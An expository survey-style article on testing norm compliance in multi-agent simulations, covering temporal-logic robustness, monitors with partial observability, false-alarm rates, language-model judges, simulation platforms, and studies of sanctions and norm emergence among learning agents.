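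- "always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

A run satisfies the formula if its robustness value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. The verdict stays the same as long as no inequality's measured value changes by more than the magnitude of the robustness value.

Formalised traffic rules suit this treatment because much of traffic law concerns distances and speeds. One such rule is to keep a safe distance at all times. If two cars travel at 25 metres per second with equally good brakes, and the driver behind needs one second to react, the safe distance is 25 metres. A gap of 30 metres gives a value of 5. If the gap later shrinks to 21 metres, the value falls to −4, and the whole drive scores −4 because "always" takes the minimum. A usable rule also needs an exception for when another car cuts in, since the driver behind can't restore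 the gap instantly. The formula can include this exception by requiring the safe distance "eventually within three seconds" after the other car changes lane.

Robustness depends on how the tester writes the formula. If the formula is F[0,10] out and "out" is expressed as a distance beyond the exit line, robustness is in metres. A robot still two metres inside the line at the tenth step scores −2, however long it stays afterwards. To get the margin in steps, the tester has to measure the clock instead and require that it never exceeds ten.

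Rules are hard to combine when their margins are in different units. A formula that joins two rules with "and" takes the lower of their margins. A car that is 2 km/h over the speed limit and one metre short of the safe distance therefore scores −2, and speeding counts as the worse offence. In metres per second the excess speed is only about 0.6, so the short gap counts as worse. Dividing each margin by a reference value, such as the largest tolerable excess, makes them comparable, but someone has to choose the reference values. The minimum also doesn't show how often a rule was broken. A run with one thirteen-step stay and a run with twelve of them both score −3, so a test report should include the number of violations as well as the worst margin.

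### When two norms conflict

When a worker blocks a robot's way out of the aisle, the aisle norm conflicts with the safety norm, so a test specification should state in advance which has priority. The test can then rank runs by their margin on the safety norm, using the margin on the aisle norm only to compare runs that are equally safe. Adding the two margins would let a robot make up for a near-collision by leaving the aisle early.

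The simulator can detect such conflicts automatically by trying every action available to the robot at each step and checking whether any of them satisfies all the norms in force. If none does, the simulator logs the step as a conflict, and the test applies the norms' order of priority to the robot's action. The robot may still be at fault for getting into the conflict. If it wasted four steps before the worker arrived, for example, it could have been out of the aisle already. To check for this, the tester can restart the run from the moment the robot enters the aisle, with the worker arriving at the same step, and see whether another course of action would have satisfied both norms.

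Priorities don't cover every case. The 2018 survey discusses two other devices:

- A permission can act as an exception to a general ban, as when a law forbids the use of private data but permits it in certain circumstances.
- A fallback duty applies once an agent has violated the main one. A customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, or failing that pay it with 5 per cent interest within 15 days, or failing that pay it with 10 per cent within a month.

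When a norm has fallback duties, a test should record which duties the agent violated and which it fulfilled. A customer who misses the payment deadline but pays with interest on day 12 has violated the first duty and fulfilled the second, and a single yes-or-no verdict can't record both facts.

Critics have argued that temporal logic cannot express real-life norms such as one that forbids collecting personal information without a court's authorisation but excuses a collector who destroys the information before anyone accesses it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan reply in the survey that the difficulty comes from a poor translation, in which "obligatory" becomes "always true" and "permitted" becomes "eventually true". They instead use the logic to describe which whole runs comply, which contain an excused breach and which contain an unexcused one. Testers need this description because they have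 complete runs to classify.

### Monitors with partial information

So far the monitor has had access to every event. In a real warehouse it would depend on sensors, and a test of enforcement should give the simulated monitor the same limits. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes three robots that move between six offices under a norm that forbids them to enter an occupied one. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. In the first step, a camera records one robot moving from office *a* to office *b*. The other two move into *a* through corridors without cameras, although *a* was occupied when they set off. Both of these moves violate the norm, but a monitor that relies only on recorded moves reports no violation.

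The monitor can detect more violations by inferring actions it did not record. In the second step, a camera records the third robot leaving office *a*. Since that robot started in office *e*, it must have entered *a* in between, when the office was occupied. No camera records the second robot in either step, so the monitor would have to infer its route from the map. Criado and Such distinguish violations that a monitor identifies, where it can determine which forbidden action took place, from those it discovers, where it can determine only that an agent broke some norm. In their evaluation, reconstructing missing actions significantly increased the number of violations detected.

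*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) gives a general account of what a limited monitor can establish. It groups each actual run with all the runs the monitor can't distinguish from it. If every run in the set violates the norm, the monitor reports a violation, and if every run complies, it reports compliance. If the set is mixed, the observations don't settle the matter and the verdict is "indifference". A monitor is sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real violation.

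Several monitors can together catch every violation of a norm even if each one misses some. In Bulling and colleagues' example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two cars must never be on the stretch at the same time. The car from the left can break this norm by entering while the other car is waiting, while it is already on the stretch, or at the same moment as it enters. Three monitors that each detect one of these cases together catch every violation and report nothing else. Checking whether a given set of monitors is good enough is PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known, and it is about as hard as model checking with the same logic.

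When better sensors are too expensive, the alternative is to weaken the norm until the existing sensors can check it. A monitor can check a norm perfectly if the sensors can determine the norm's condition, its deadline and the behaviour it regulates. Otherwise, Alechina and colleagues construct the closest norm that the monitor can check without false positives. If the limit is 60 mph but the camera can only detect whether a car is above 70, the closest such norm forbids speeds above 70, so cars travelling between 60 and 70 are not caught.

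The price can be worked out for the aisle too. Suppose a scanner replaces the sensors and registers which robots are inside only at every fifth step:

| Consecutive scans with the robot inside | Possible length of stay | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | up to 9 steps | complied |
| 2 | 6 to 14 steps | unknown |
| 3 or more | at least 11 steps | violated |

The closest norm that never wrongly flags a robot is therefore "no robot may be inside at three scans in a row". If robots arrive at random moments, it catches one in five of the eleven-step stays, three in five of the thirteen-step stays, and every stay of fifteen steps or more. Flagging a robot after two scans in a row catches every violation but also wrongly flags some robots that stayed for only six steps. Achilleos, Francalanza and colleagues define optimal monitors for approximations in both directions. Avoiding false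 accusations is usually better when a penalty follows automatically, but a developer who will look at every flagged run may prefer to catch every violation.

Approximation can also change behaviour. A robot that enters just after a scan can stay for fourteen steps without risking a penalty, and a robot that learns from rewards may well discover this. The effective limit for robots that have learned the timing is then fourteen steps, regardless of the written norm.

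In large systems, the agents themselves may do the monitoring. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes this because a separate monitor can be a considerable burden when there are many agents. It gives agents a reason to watch one another by borrowing from scrip systems, which are economies that run on an artificial currency. Its simulations support the theory for groups of 1,000 agents or more. The accuracy of this monitoring depends on whether the agents find it worthwhile, so a tester can't assume that it is fixed.

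### False alarms, and two separate logs

Noisy sensors can cause a monitor to miss violations or flag compliant actions. When violations are rare, most of even a good monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose robots perform 10,000 actions, of which 100 are violations, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of the violations but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the compliant actions. It raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

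| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Compliant actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are correct, or about a third. If a robot loses priority for fifty steps after each alarm, compliant robots lose 9,900 steps of priority in total. A second monitor with the same error rates, used to confirm each alarm, would leave about 90 true alarms and 4 false ones. This works only if the two monitors' errors are independent, which they won't be if both rely on the same dirty lens.

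The alarms also distort comparisons. If a change to the software doubled the violations to 200, the monitor would raise 386 alarms instead of 293, an increase of about a third. A tester who knows the error rates can correct for this. The true violation rate is the alarm rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the original 293 alarms, this gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01, the correct 1 per cent.

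A simulation can supply the error rates because it contains the true state of every robot. For each stay, a test should therefore log what happened, what the sensors registered, the monitor's verdict and any sanction that followed. Compliance should be calculated from the true events, and the monitor's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with those events. If a test logs only verdicts, robots that have learned to time their stays around the scanner look the same as robots that have learned to obey, because the alarms stop in both cases.

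The code that determines what actually happened should also be separate from the monitor's code. If both use the same function to count steps and it is off by one, they will agree on the wrong result.

### Norms in words and language models as judges

Some norms, such as "Do not be rude to customers", are hard to check this way because they specify no time limit or physical area. A tester can instead give a language model the norm and a transcript of the run and ask whether the agent complied. The model then serves as the monitor and, like any other monitor, has error rates that someone must measure, usually by comparing its answers with those of human raters.

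*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* reports one such comparison from 2026. It covers five everyday norms, such as knocking before entering a room and keeping one's place in a queue. Each norm appears in six short stories, which differ in whether a character follows it and how bystanders react. Five models answered eight questions about each of the thirty stories, first as text and then as comic strips. The questions included what the norm was, whether someone broke it and whether anyone scolded the offender. The paper also describes earlier work on simulated households that asked models only whether a violation occurred.

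On the written stories, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly more than 96 per cent of the time. All five models did worse on the comic strips. They also had trouble with complex norms, such as the metanorm in one version of each story, where a character punishes bystanders for failing to punish the offender. This weakness matters for tests of enforcement, where the judge has to follow who sanctioned whom and for what.

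Two of the paper's authors settled the correct answers by discussion. Two outside raters each checked the stories for one norm. Together, they matched the authors' answers on 95 of 96 questions about the written versions and 92 of 96 about the comic strips. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The values were 0.93 and 0.90. Kappa is especially useful when violations are rare. If one action in a hundred is a violation, a judge that always answers "complied" will agree with the human raters on 99 per cent of cases, but its kappa will be 0.

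These results are encouraging for short, clear stories about familiar norms, but they are weaker evidence for anything else. GPT-4o wrote the stories it was tested on, which may have made them easier for it to understand. The outside raters covered only two of the five norms, and people from other cultures might disagree about punctuality or queueing. The models all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the 96 per cent figure does not measure newer ones, which may do better.

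A character also breaks the norm in twenty of the thirty stories, a far higher rate than a normal run would have. Suppose a judge correctly classified 96 per cent of violations and 96 per cent of compliant actions. Among the 10,000 warehouse actions, it would raise 96 correct alarms and 396 false ones, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. A tester should therefore measure the judge's two error rates separately, on transcripts from the system under test. Planting known violations, including subtle ones, among the simulation's ordinary transcripts can help.

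It also helps to give the judge as little to decide as possible. Suppose a norm forbids a sales agent from telling customers that an item is in stock when it isn't. The simulator already has the inventory data, so the language model only has to extract what the agent told the customer, and a line of ordinary code can compare that with the inventory.

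## Simulation platforms for agents with programmed norms

Checking the aisle norm requires a simulated warehouse. Few testers write one from scratch, because existing platforms already provide a clock, a space and a way to run many agents at once. These platforms differ mainly in how much support they provide for norms.

NetLogo and Repast are general agent simulators, and the tester has to program any norms. Jason is a platform for programming BDI agents. JaCaMo extends Jason with an organisation, and the tester writes its roles and obligations separately from the agents. PRESAGE2 simulates societies of agents under shared rules, and the software for electronic institutions guides agents through fixed protocols. NormLab is a tool for norm synthesis, in which a program derives the norms that a designer would otherwise write. SUMO simulates road traffic, and the thesis *Norm-based distributed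 controllers in a Multi-Agent System* extends it with traffic controllers that issue norms to vehicles and fine vehicles that break them.

| Platform | What represents the norm | What detects violations | What the tester can vary | What the log can hold | Development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NetLogo, Repast | lines of code in the agents or the environment | code the tester writes | anything the tester programs | any variable the tester selects | active in the 2020s |
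| Jason | beliefs and plans inside each agent | the agents, or code the tester adds to the environment | each agent's beliefs, goals and plans | actions and messages | active in the 2020s |
| JaCaMo | obligations attached to roles | the organisation's norm interpreter | agents and organisation, separately | obligations created, fulfilled and missed | active in the 2020s |
| PRESAGE2 | rules about the state of the society | a rule engine | agents, network and rules | the state of the society over time | research software of the 2010s |
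| Electronic institutions | roles and protocols | the institution's software, which can block an illegal message | agents and protocols | messages | research software of the 2000s and 2010s |
| NormLab | rules that forbid an action in a given situation | a program that looks for conflicts, such as collisions | the synthesis method and the agents' compliance | conflicts, and norms added or dropped | research software of the 2010s |
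| SUMO with norms | instructions from controllers to vehicles | the controllers | roads, traffic, drivers and sanctions | positions, speeds and travel times | SUMO active in the 2020s, norms from a thesis |

In NetLogo, the aisle norm could be a line in each robot's program that makes it leave after ten steps, along with a probability that the robot ignores the line. The tester can then find out how many overstaying robots it takes to block the aisle. The tester can't find out whether a harsher penalty would make them leave sooner, because their compliance is fixed in advance. To study the penalty, the tester would also have to program how a robot weighs it.

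In JaCaMo, the obligation is data stored outside the robots' programs. A robot can look it up and decide whether to comply, and the tester can relax the limit from ten steps to twelve without changing any robot. But JaCaMo has no warehouse floor, so the tester has to program the queue, the driving times and the blocked exits. Yan and colleagues instead put the norms inside the agents, giving each one its own engine for processing norms and sanctions. This suits a group without a central authority, but the tester would have to collect and compare twenty sets of norm records.

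Viana, Cunha and colleagues add norms to Jason differently in *A Framework for Supporting Simulation with Normative Agents*. Their framework, JSAN, has separate components for generating norms, giving agents goals, moving agents around, reporting what happened and holding each agent's strategy towards norms. A "social" agent complies regardless of its own goals, a "rebellious" one pursues its goals regardless of punishment, and a "selfish" one weighs punishments and rewards by their effect on its goals. A tester could run the warehouse with twenty social robots, then replace five with rebellious ones without changing anything else. Viana and colleagues describe two applications, rescues from landslide areas and crime prevention, but both were still plans.

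The dates in the last column matter because research software often stops being updated when its project ends, and it may not run on a current computer. For a small norm like the one in the aisle, reimplementing an old tool's idea in a maintained simulator could well take less time than repairing the tool.

### Testing the simulation itself

A simulation can contain mistakes of its own on any platform. Gürcan, Dikenelli and Bernon (2013), in *A generic testing framework for agent-based simulation models*, propose a way to look for them at the level of the agent, the group and the whole simulation. A tester agent can read the state of everything in the simulation but is invisible to the other agents, so it doesn't affect what they do. Fake agents stand in for real ones and send prepared messages and replies.

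For the warehouse, the tests might look like this:

- **Agent.** The tester places one robot in the aisle with a fake scheduler and checks that the robot asks for the exit, drives out and reports its position correctly. Tests at this level cover an agent's behaviours, its messages, and whether it reaches a given state in reasonable time.
- **Group.** Two robots meet at the entrance under the real scheduler, and the one with a penalty has to give way. These tests cover protocols between real agents and look for known outputs from known inputs.
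- **Whole simulation.** All twenty robots run together. With the ten-step limit, full compliance and jobs that take twelve steps without an interruption, the aisle should serve twenty jobs in 360 steps, as calculated earlier. Other tests at this level try illegal inputs, different starting conditions and loads heavy enough to make the program crash.

Gürcan and colleagues implemented the framework for Repast and for MASON, another general simulator, and tried it on a model of nerve pathways in the human body. At the agent level, they tested whether a simulated motor neuron fires like neurons recorded in people. Where a correct result is hard to define in code, the tester agent can display a graph for a person to accept or reject. Faults in the simulator itself are harder to find from inside it. One remedy, which Gürcan and colleagues take from earlier work, is to rebuild the model on a second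 simulator and compare the results.

The framework does not treat norms specially, so the tester has to choose assertions carefully. The assertion "No robot stays longer than ten steps" would fail whenever a robot deliberately overstays, even if the software is working correctly. A better test of the software is to assert that every unexcused overstay produces a violation record and a fifty-step loss of priority. The experiment can then measure how often robots overstay.

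### What a dedicated platform would need

In 2013, Balke and colleagues found that existing simulators mostly dealt with synchronisation, reporting, communication and networks. Of the simulators they named, only Jason represented what goes on in an agent's mind. They outlined a platform for the whole life cycle of a norm and used three scenarios to work out what it would need.

The first scenario is the culture of graffiti artists. Artists gain status by painting in difficult styles and risky places, and can rise from "toy" to king or queen. A ranking of styles determines which work may cover another. Artists who ignore it may have a line painted through their own work, or face violence. Crew members share the credit for a painting, and each is less likely to be held responsible for it. The scenario contains norms, ranks, groups and sanctions, all of which arose without a designer.

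In the second scenario, a newcomer called Divya visits a park in a virtual world. She doesn't know whether she may sit on the grass, whether she has to pay for a drink, what to do with the empty cup or how to greet a stranger. She also doesn't know whether what she learns will hold in other parks, or in this one next month. The scenario is mainly about identifying norms. If researchers write the norms themselves, they may design a learning method that works only for those norms, so Balke and colleagues suggest letting people control some of the agents and bring their own norms.

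The third scenario is file sharing on Gnutella, a network in which users download files from each other's computers. Under an informal norm, users should share the files they download, but nothing enforces this, and sharing uses bandwidth. According to a 2000 study that Balke and colleagues cite, 70 per cent of users shared nothing. A simulation could compare rules imposed from above with norms that users develop themselves, such as disconnecting from anyone who only downloads.

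From these scenarios they derived a long list of requirements, of which the main ones are:

- an explicit form for norms that agents can pass on, and support for the different ways of creating one;
- a detector for regular behaviour, with a threshold of independent evidence, since a punishment may be nothing more than a private quarrel;
- agents that can reason about norms alongside their goals, and keep track of reputation, trust, emotions and values;
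- messages to individuals and groups, payments and gossip;
- networks that change during a run, with separate ones for who is connected to whom, who shares an interest and who can observe whom;
- the interchangeable mechanisms already mentioned.

Later tools have met parts of this list. JaCaMo and the language of Yan and colleagues represent norms explicitly, JSAN makes an agent's strategy exchangeable, and norm-synthesis tools create norms during a run. But these features are mostly found in separate programs. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) observe in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* that work on norm synthesis concentrates on finding a suitable set of norms and assumes that agents will adopt them or that the system will regiment them. Other researchers study how norms spread but do not represent those norms explicitly.

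Morris-Martin and colleagues propose combining the two. An agent that finds a norm unhelpful could request a change from a "synthesizer" agent, which would draft a new norm. The synthesizers would then vote on it, a final authority would approve it, and the norm would count as emerged once enough agents adopted it. Their position paper doesn't test the framework. Of the three scenarios, file sharing would be the easiest to build with current tools, because it involves few actions and they are easy to count. The virtual park needs agents that can interpret unfamiliar behaviour, so it is closer to the environments for learning and language-model agents.

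### Hints and sanctions in a simulated pandemic

In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) made the kind of comparison Balke and colleagues had in mind, swapping one way of reacting to violations for another. They built their own scenario in Mesa, a general simulator, to test whether norms emerge sooner when agents can also react more mildly than by punishing.

In one simulation, 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, move between their homes, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic for 2,000 steps. Each agent's goal is to rest, hike, shop or get vaccinated. The probability of infection is 80 per cent, and vaccination is 50 per cent effective. The norm forbids agents with visible symptoms from being in any of the three public places.

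The agents themselves detect violations, but they often misjudge one another's health, so some agents will be sanctioned despite doing nothing wrong. A healthy agent looks ill 20 per cent of the time, and a critically ill one looks healthy 10 per cent of the time.

The agents learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation and adjusts it with experience. An agent loses 2 points if it dies and 1 if others force it into quarantine. It gains or loses 1 depending on whether it reaches its goal, and 0.5 depending on whether it complies with the norm. Tzeng and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 runs. They compared five societies:

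- In Primitive, agents pursue their goals and don't react to one another.
- In Penalty, they can force a violator into quarantine.
- In Tell, they can also warn a violator explicitly that quarantine may follow. The warning has half the weight of an actual quarantine.
- In Emote, they can instead show disapproval, which works as a mild immediate punishment, and violators may feel guilty.
- Nest is the same as Emote, except that agents also take disapproval as a hint that quarantine may follow. The hint has 30 per cent of the weight of a quarantine.

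A society with more reactions would give its agents more to learn from, so Tzeng and colleagues set the total probability of a reaction at 38 per cent in every society except Primitive. In Penalty, the reaction is always quarantine. In the other three, the probability is 20 per cent for quarantine and 18 per cent for the milder reaction.

| Result once the society had settled | Primitive | Penalty | Tell | Emote | Nest |
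| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy agents (%) | 46.31 | 77.60 | 76.27 | 67.11 | 97.54 |
| Infected agents (%) | 13.29 | 2.65 | 2.96 | 3.78 | 0.22 |
| Dead agents (%) | 41.01 | 19.75 | 20.78 | 29.10 | 2.08 |
| Vaccinated agents (%) | 82.41 | 36.72 | 35.33 | 32.69 | 93.57 |
| Share of infected agents at home | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

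Nest did best on every measure. The most informative comparison is with Emote, because the two differ only in whether agents treat disapproval as a forecast. The death rate was about 29 per cent with Emote and 2 per cent with Nest. Tell differs from Nest in more than one way, so the gap in their results doesn't show that a hint works better than a warning.

It's less clear that Nest did better because it enforced the isolation norm. Tzeng and colleagues say that a norm has emerged when more than 90 per cent of agents follow it. By this standard, infected agents learned to stay at home in every society except Primitive, and Nest's compliance rate of 0.99 is only slightly above the 0.95 or 0.96 of the others. The societies differed much more in vaccination, which no norm required. Only about a third of the agents in Penalty, Tell and Emote were vaccinated, far fewer than in Primitive, where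 nobody reacted to anything. This is possibly because the clinic counts as a public place, so a healthy agent that goes there for a vaccination may look ill to the others and end up in quarantine. If so, enforcement discouraged the agents from protecting themselves, but this doesn't explain why the same thing didn't happen in Nest.

The paper is also inconsistent about Emote. According to one figure caption, Emote had fewer infected and dead agents than the other baselines, but in the results above it ranks behind both Penalty and Tell. The agents always understand one another and never lie, so hints are more reliable than they would be among people.

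### Fines on a ring road

In the pandemic simulation, the size of each sanction stayed fixed. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019), Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz let the system change its sanctions while the traffic simulation is running. Their method initially handled one norm at a time, and they later extended it to several.

The example for the extended method is a two-lane ring road. The city council wants cars to complete a lap quickly and as few of them as possible to stop. One norm limits the speed to 50 km/h, with a fine of 100 euros, and another requires a gap of two metres, with a fine of 20 euros. The number of cars can change, and an obstacle may block part of the road, so a fine that works well in light traffic may work badly in heavy traffic.

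Each car ranks the possible ways of driving and has a budget for each. A "brave" car prefers to go fast even if it has to pay, while a "cautious" one prefers to go slowly. Each car chooses the highest-ranked way of driving it can afford, including any fines. The system records how often cars obey each norm and whether the council's objectives are met. From these records, a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, learns how obedience relates to the objectives. If obeying a norm turns out to hinder the objectives, the system can account for this when it changes the fine.

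An invented example shows why it helps to know the drivers' preferences. Of 100 drivers, 40 prefer to drive at 50 km/h anyway, 40 would pay up to 60 euros to go faster, and 20 would pay up to 120 euros.

| Fine for speeding | Cars that keep to the limit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 60 euros | 40 |
| 70 to 120 euros | 80 |
| 130 euros | 100 |

The fourteen possible fines from 0 to 130 euros, in steps of ten, produce only three different traffic patterns. A search that uses the drivers' budgets needs to test only one fine per pattern, whereas one that ignores them might test 70, 80 and 90 euros even though all three produce the same traffic.

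In a traffic simulator, the two search methods proposed by Dell'Anna and colleagues settled on a sanction faster than methods that didn't use information about drivers' preferences. The extended version offers six methods for revising several sanctions together. All of these methods depend on estimates of those preferences, which Dell'Anna and colleagues assume are accurate. If the 20 most determined drivers in the example would actually pay 150 euros, a fine of 130 would leave all of them speeding. Whether real drivers would respond to fines this way also depends partly on how well the traffic model is calibrated, and a faster search doesn't show that they would. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) moved from revising sanctions to revising the norms themselves.

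### What a shared scenario makes possible

Even studies of the same subject can be impossible to compare. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) also simulates autonomous cars, but they begin without any norms. A program detects situations in which cars might collide, treats each one as a game between the cars, and creates norms that they can adopt. The experiment succeeds if all cars end up with the same norms and none would gain by switching to others. Dell'Anna and colleagues measure how quickly a sanction settles, and the thesis on SUMO demonstrates what its controllers can do. The three studies use different cars, norms and definitions of success, so their results don't show which approach works best. Likewise, the pandemic results don't show whether hints would work better than fines on a ring road.

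The Multi-Agent Programming Contest, an annual event that began in 2005, gives every team the same scenario. *From testing agent systems to a scalable simulation platform*, by Ahlbrecht, Dix and Schlesinger, describes its first ten years. At the first contest, each team had to program the environment as well as the agents. From 2006, the organisers ran the environment on their own server, MASSim, and the teams' agents connected to it over the internet. At every step, the server sends each agent what it can perceive, waits for the agents to choose actions, then carries out all the actions together. An agent that misses the time limit does nothing in that step. Teams play against each other in the same simulated world, so differences in their scores come from the agents.

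The organisers expected agents to cooperate of their own accord, but in the early scenarios, which involved collecting food or gold, agents could do well alone and mostly worked that way. In 2008 the organisers introduced cows, which a team had to drive into its corral. A single agent usually scattered the herd, so several had to coordinate their positions. Later versions had gates that one agent had to hold open for another. From 2011, agents on a simulated Mars had different roles, such as explorers that look for water and repairers that restore damaged teammates. A scenario for testing the aisle norm likewise has to make the robots get in one another's way.

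The shared scenario also produced evidence in favour of dedicated agent platforms. The proportion of teams using one rose from 33 per cent in 2011 to 80 per cent in 2013, and a team using one won the Mars scenario every year. However, experienced teams may simply have preferred these platforms. Preparing a team took between 150 and 840 hours of work and between 1,000 and 11,000 lines of code. Debugging usually took the most time, even with as few as twenty agents.

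The contest measures how well teams reach their goals, so it doesn't test norms. A contest for norm-governed systems would also have to record violations and sanctions, and weigh them by a set rule against the points a team scores. It would have to deal with central control too, because in the early scenarios one agent could decide everything for its team, and a test of norms would then have involved a single decision-maker. The organisers made central control harder by using larger maps and more agents.

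MASSim can coordinate about a hundred agents, but simulations of traffic, energy or logistics may need tens of thousands. Ahlbrecht and colleagues give two main reasons for the limit. The server is a Java program that is hard to spread over many computers, and the messages between server and agents take up a lot of network capacity. Another approach is to connect an existing traffic simulator to an agent platform, but combining the commercial simulator AIMSUN with the agent platform JADE proved extremely difficult without access to AIMSUN's source code.

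They therefore began work on a new platform, MASeRaTi, which divides a simulation among the machines of a computing cluster. The simulated world has to be the same on every machine, but an agent can exist on one machine and move to another. MASeRaTi is also meant to let a designer simulate part of a system as individual agents and describe the rest by overall quantities, such as the flow of traffic along a road. This could save much computing time in a test of norms, provided that the tester draws the boundary between the two parts in the right place. If traffic is represented only as a flow of 900 cars an hour with an average speed, a monitor can't find out which drivers broke the speed limit and should be fined.

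## Simulated societies of learning agents and language-model agents

A tester can find the line of code that makes a NetLogo robot leave the aisle after ten steps. A robot that learned from rewards has no such line, and a language-model agent may not act on the norm in its prompt. With both, the tester has to infer from behaviour which norm the group follows, if any.

A regular pattern of behavior doesn't prove that a norm exists. Suppose robots with heavy loads usually enter the aisle first. The robots may punish any lightly loaded robot that goes ahead of them, or the heavy goods may be on the shelves beside the entrance. To find out, the tester can move the heavy goods, or add a lightly loaded robot that enters first and see whether the others react. These tests require control over the surroundings and some of the agents.

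### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

Robots that train together adapt to one another's habits. If twenty robots all learn to pass on the left, they will do well together but may block an aisle when they first meet a robot that passes on the right. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of tests for this problem. Its example is a company that doesn't know whether its driverless cars will be a small minority or the majority on the road, or who else will be driving.

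In Melting Pot, a test scenario has two parts. The substrate is the physical world: the map, the objects and the rules by which they change. The background agents are the other inhabitants, which the tested agents have never met. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but not in the scenario itself. If agents do well in training and badly in the test, the unfamiliar company is therefore the likely cause. There are three kinds of scenario:

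- **Resident.** The tested agents outnumber the background agents. This shows whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- **Visitor.** The background agents are the majority. This can show whether an agent picks up the conventions of a group it has just joined.
- **Universalization.** Copies of a single tested agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

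One substrate resembles the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays off only if the partner cooperates. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in training as selfish agents. With unfamiliar partners, their scores fell closer to those of agents acting at random, because they had met only cooperators in training and defectors could exploit them. In a chemistry game, one group did well in training and with unfamiliar partners but badly in the universalization scenario, where every player is a copy of the same agent, because its members had specialised in different jobs. A warehouse manager who plans to copy the best robot's software to the other nineteen would want to run that test first.

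*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Some scenarios contain an unannounced convention. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a field of 348 berry plants in red, green and blue, and can replant unripe berries in another colour. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of berries of its colour. An agent gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other.

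If all the berries are unripe, about 0.2 of them ripen per step when the colours are evenly mixed, and about 0.6 when the whole field is one colour. For an agent that prefers red and eats whatever ripens, the field produces the following:

| Field | Berries ripening per step | Average points per berry | Points per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly mixed | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| All green | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
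| All red | 0.61 | 2 | 1.21 |

In one visitor scenario, four agents that prefer red join twelve that plant green. The visitors are too few to turn the field red, but a green field is better for them than a mixed one.

The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the tested agents, which does not measure compliance. A visitor that eats green berries and never plants any could score well while leaving the planting to others. To check compliance with the planting convention, a tester has to log planting separately. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest measuring the average reward of the background agents and how equally it is distributed, which would show whether visitors do well by making the background agents worse off.

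Even the reward scores can be misleading. They usually run from 0 for an agent that acts at random to 1 for one that trained directly on the scenario. In a game called Coins, the random agent did so badly that every tested algorithm appeared successful, although none had learned to cooperate. In some cooking scenarios, the random agent got the best score because it stayed out of the way of competent cooks.

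### Learning norms from punishment

Two earlier lines of experiments used berry fields like this one to study how agents learn to follow and enforce norms. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a foraging game in which some berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had difficulty learning what had harmed them. A taboo on eating those berries helped, because other agents punished violators before the poison took effect.

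Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a "silly rule". With the extra taboo, agents learned to punish violations and comply with taboos faster and more stably, possibly because they had more chances to learn about punishment. For example, if an agent sees someone eat a poisonous berry once in a thousand steps and a forbidden harmless berry four times, it has five chances to learn instead of one. The advantage appeared in the middle stages of learning, so a tester who measured only at the end of a long training run might miss it.

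The designers decided what was taboo in that game, but *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) left this to the agents. Agents can zap one another with a beam. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second zap soon afterwards removes it for another 25 and deducts 10 points from it. Every agent learns of every zap, and of every occasion when one agent had another in range and didn't zap it, which counts as approval.

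Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of another agent's behaviour. The agent earns a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval and, in the main experiments, loses twice as much for zapping when the classifier doesn't. Vinitsky and colleagues tested this method in Allelopathic Harvest and in a game where apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

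In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups without it. In 20 runs of the berry game, the dominant colour came to cover more than half of the field on average. The number of zaps in that game hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from how the agents used them. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. By the figures in the table, an all-blue field gives every agent 0.61 points per step, while an all-red field would give half the agents 1.21 and the rest 0.61. A test that only checks whether a norm emerged would rate the blue groups as highly as the red ones.

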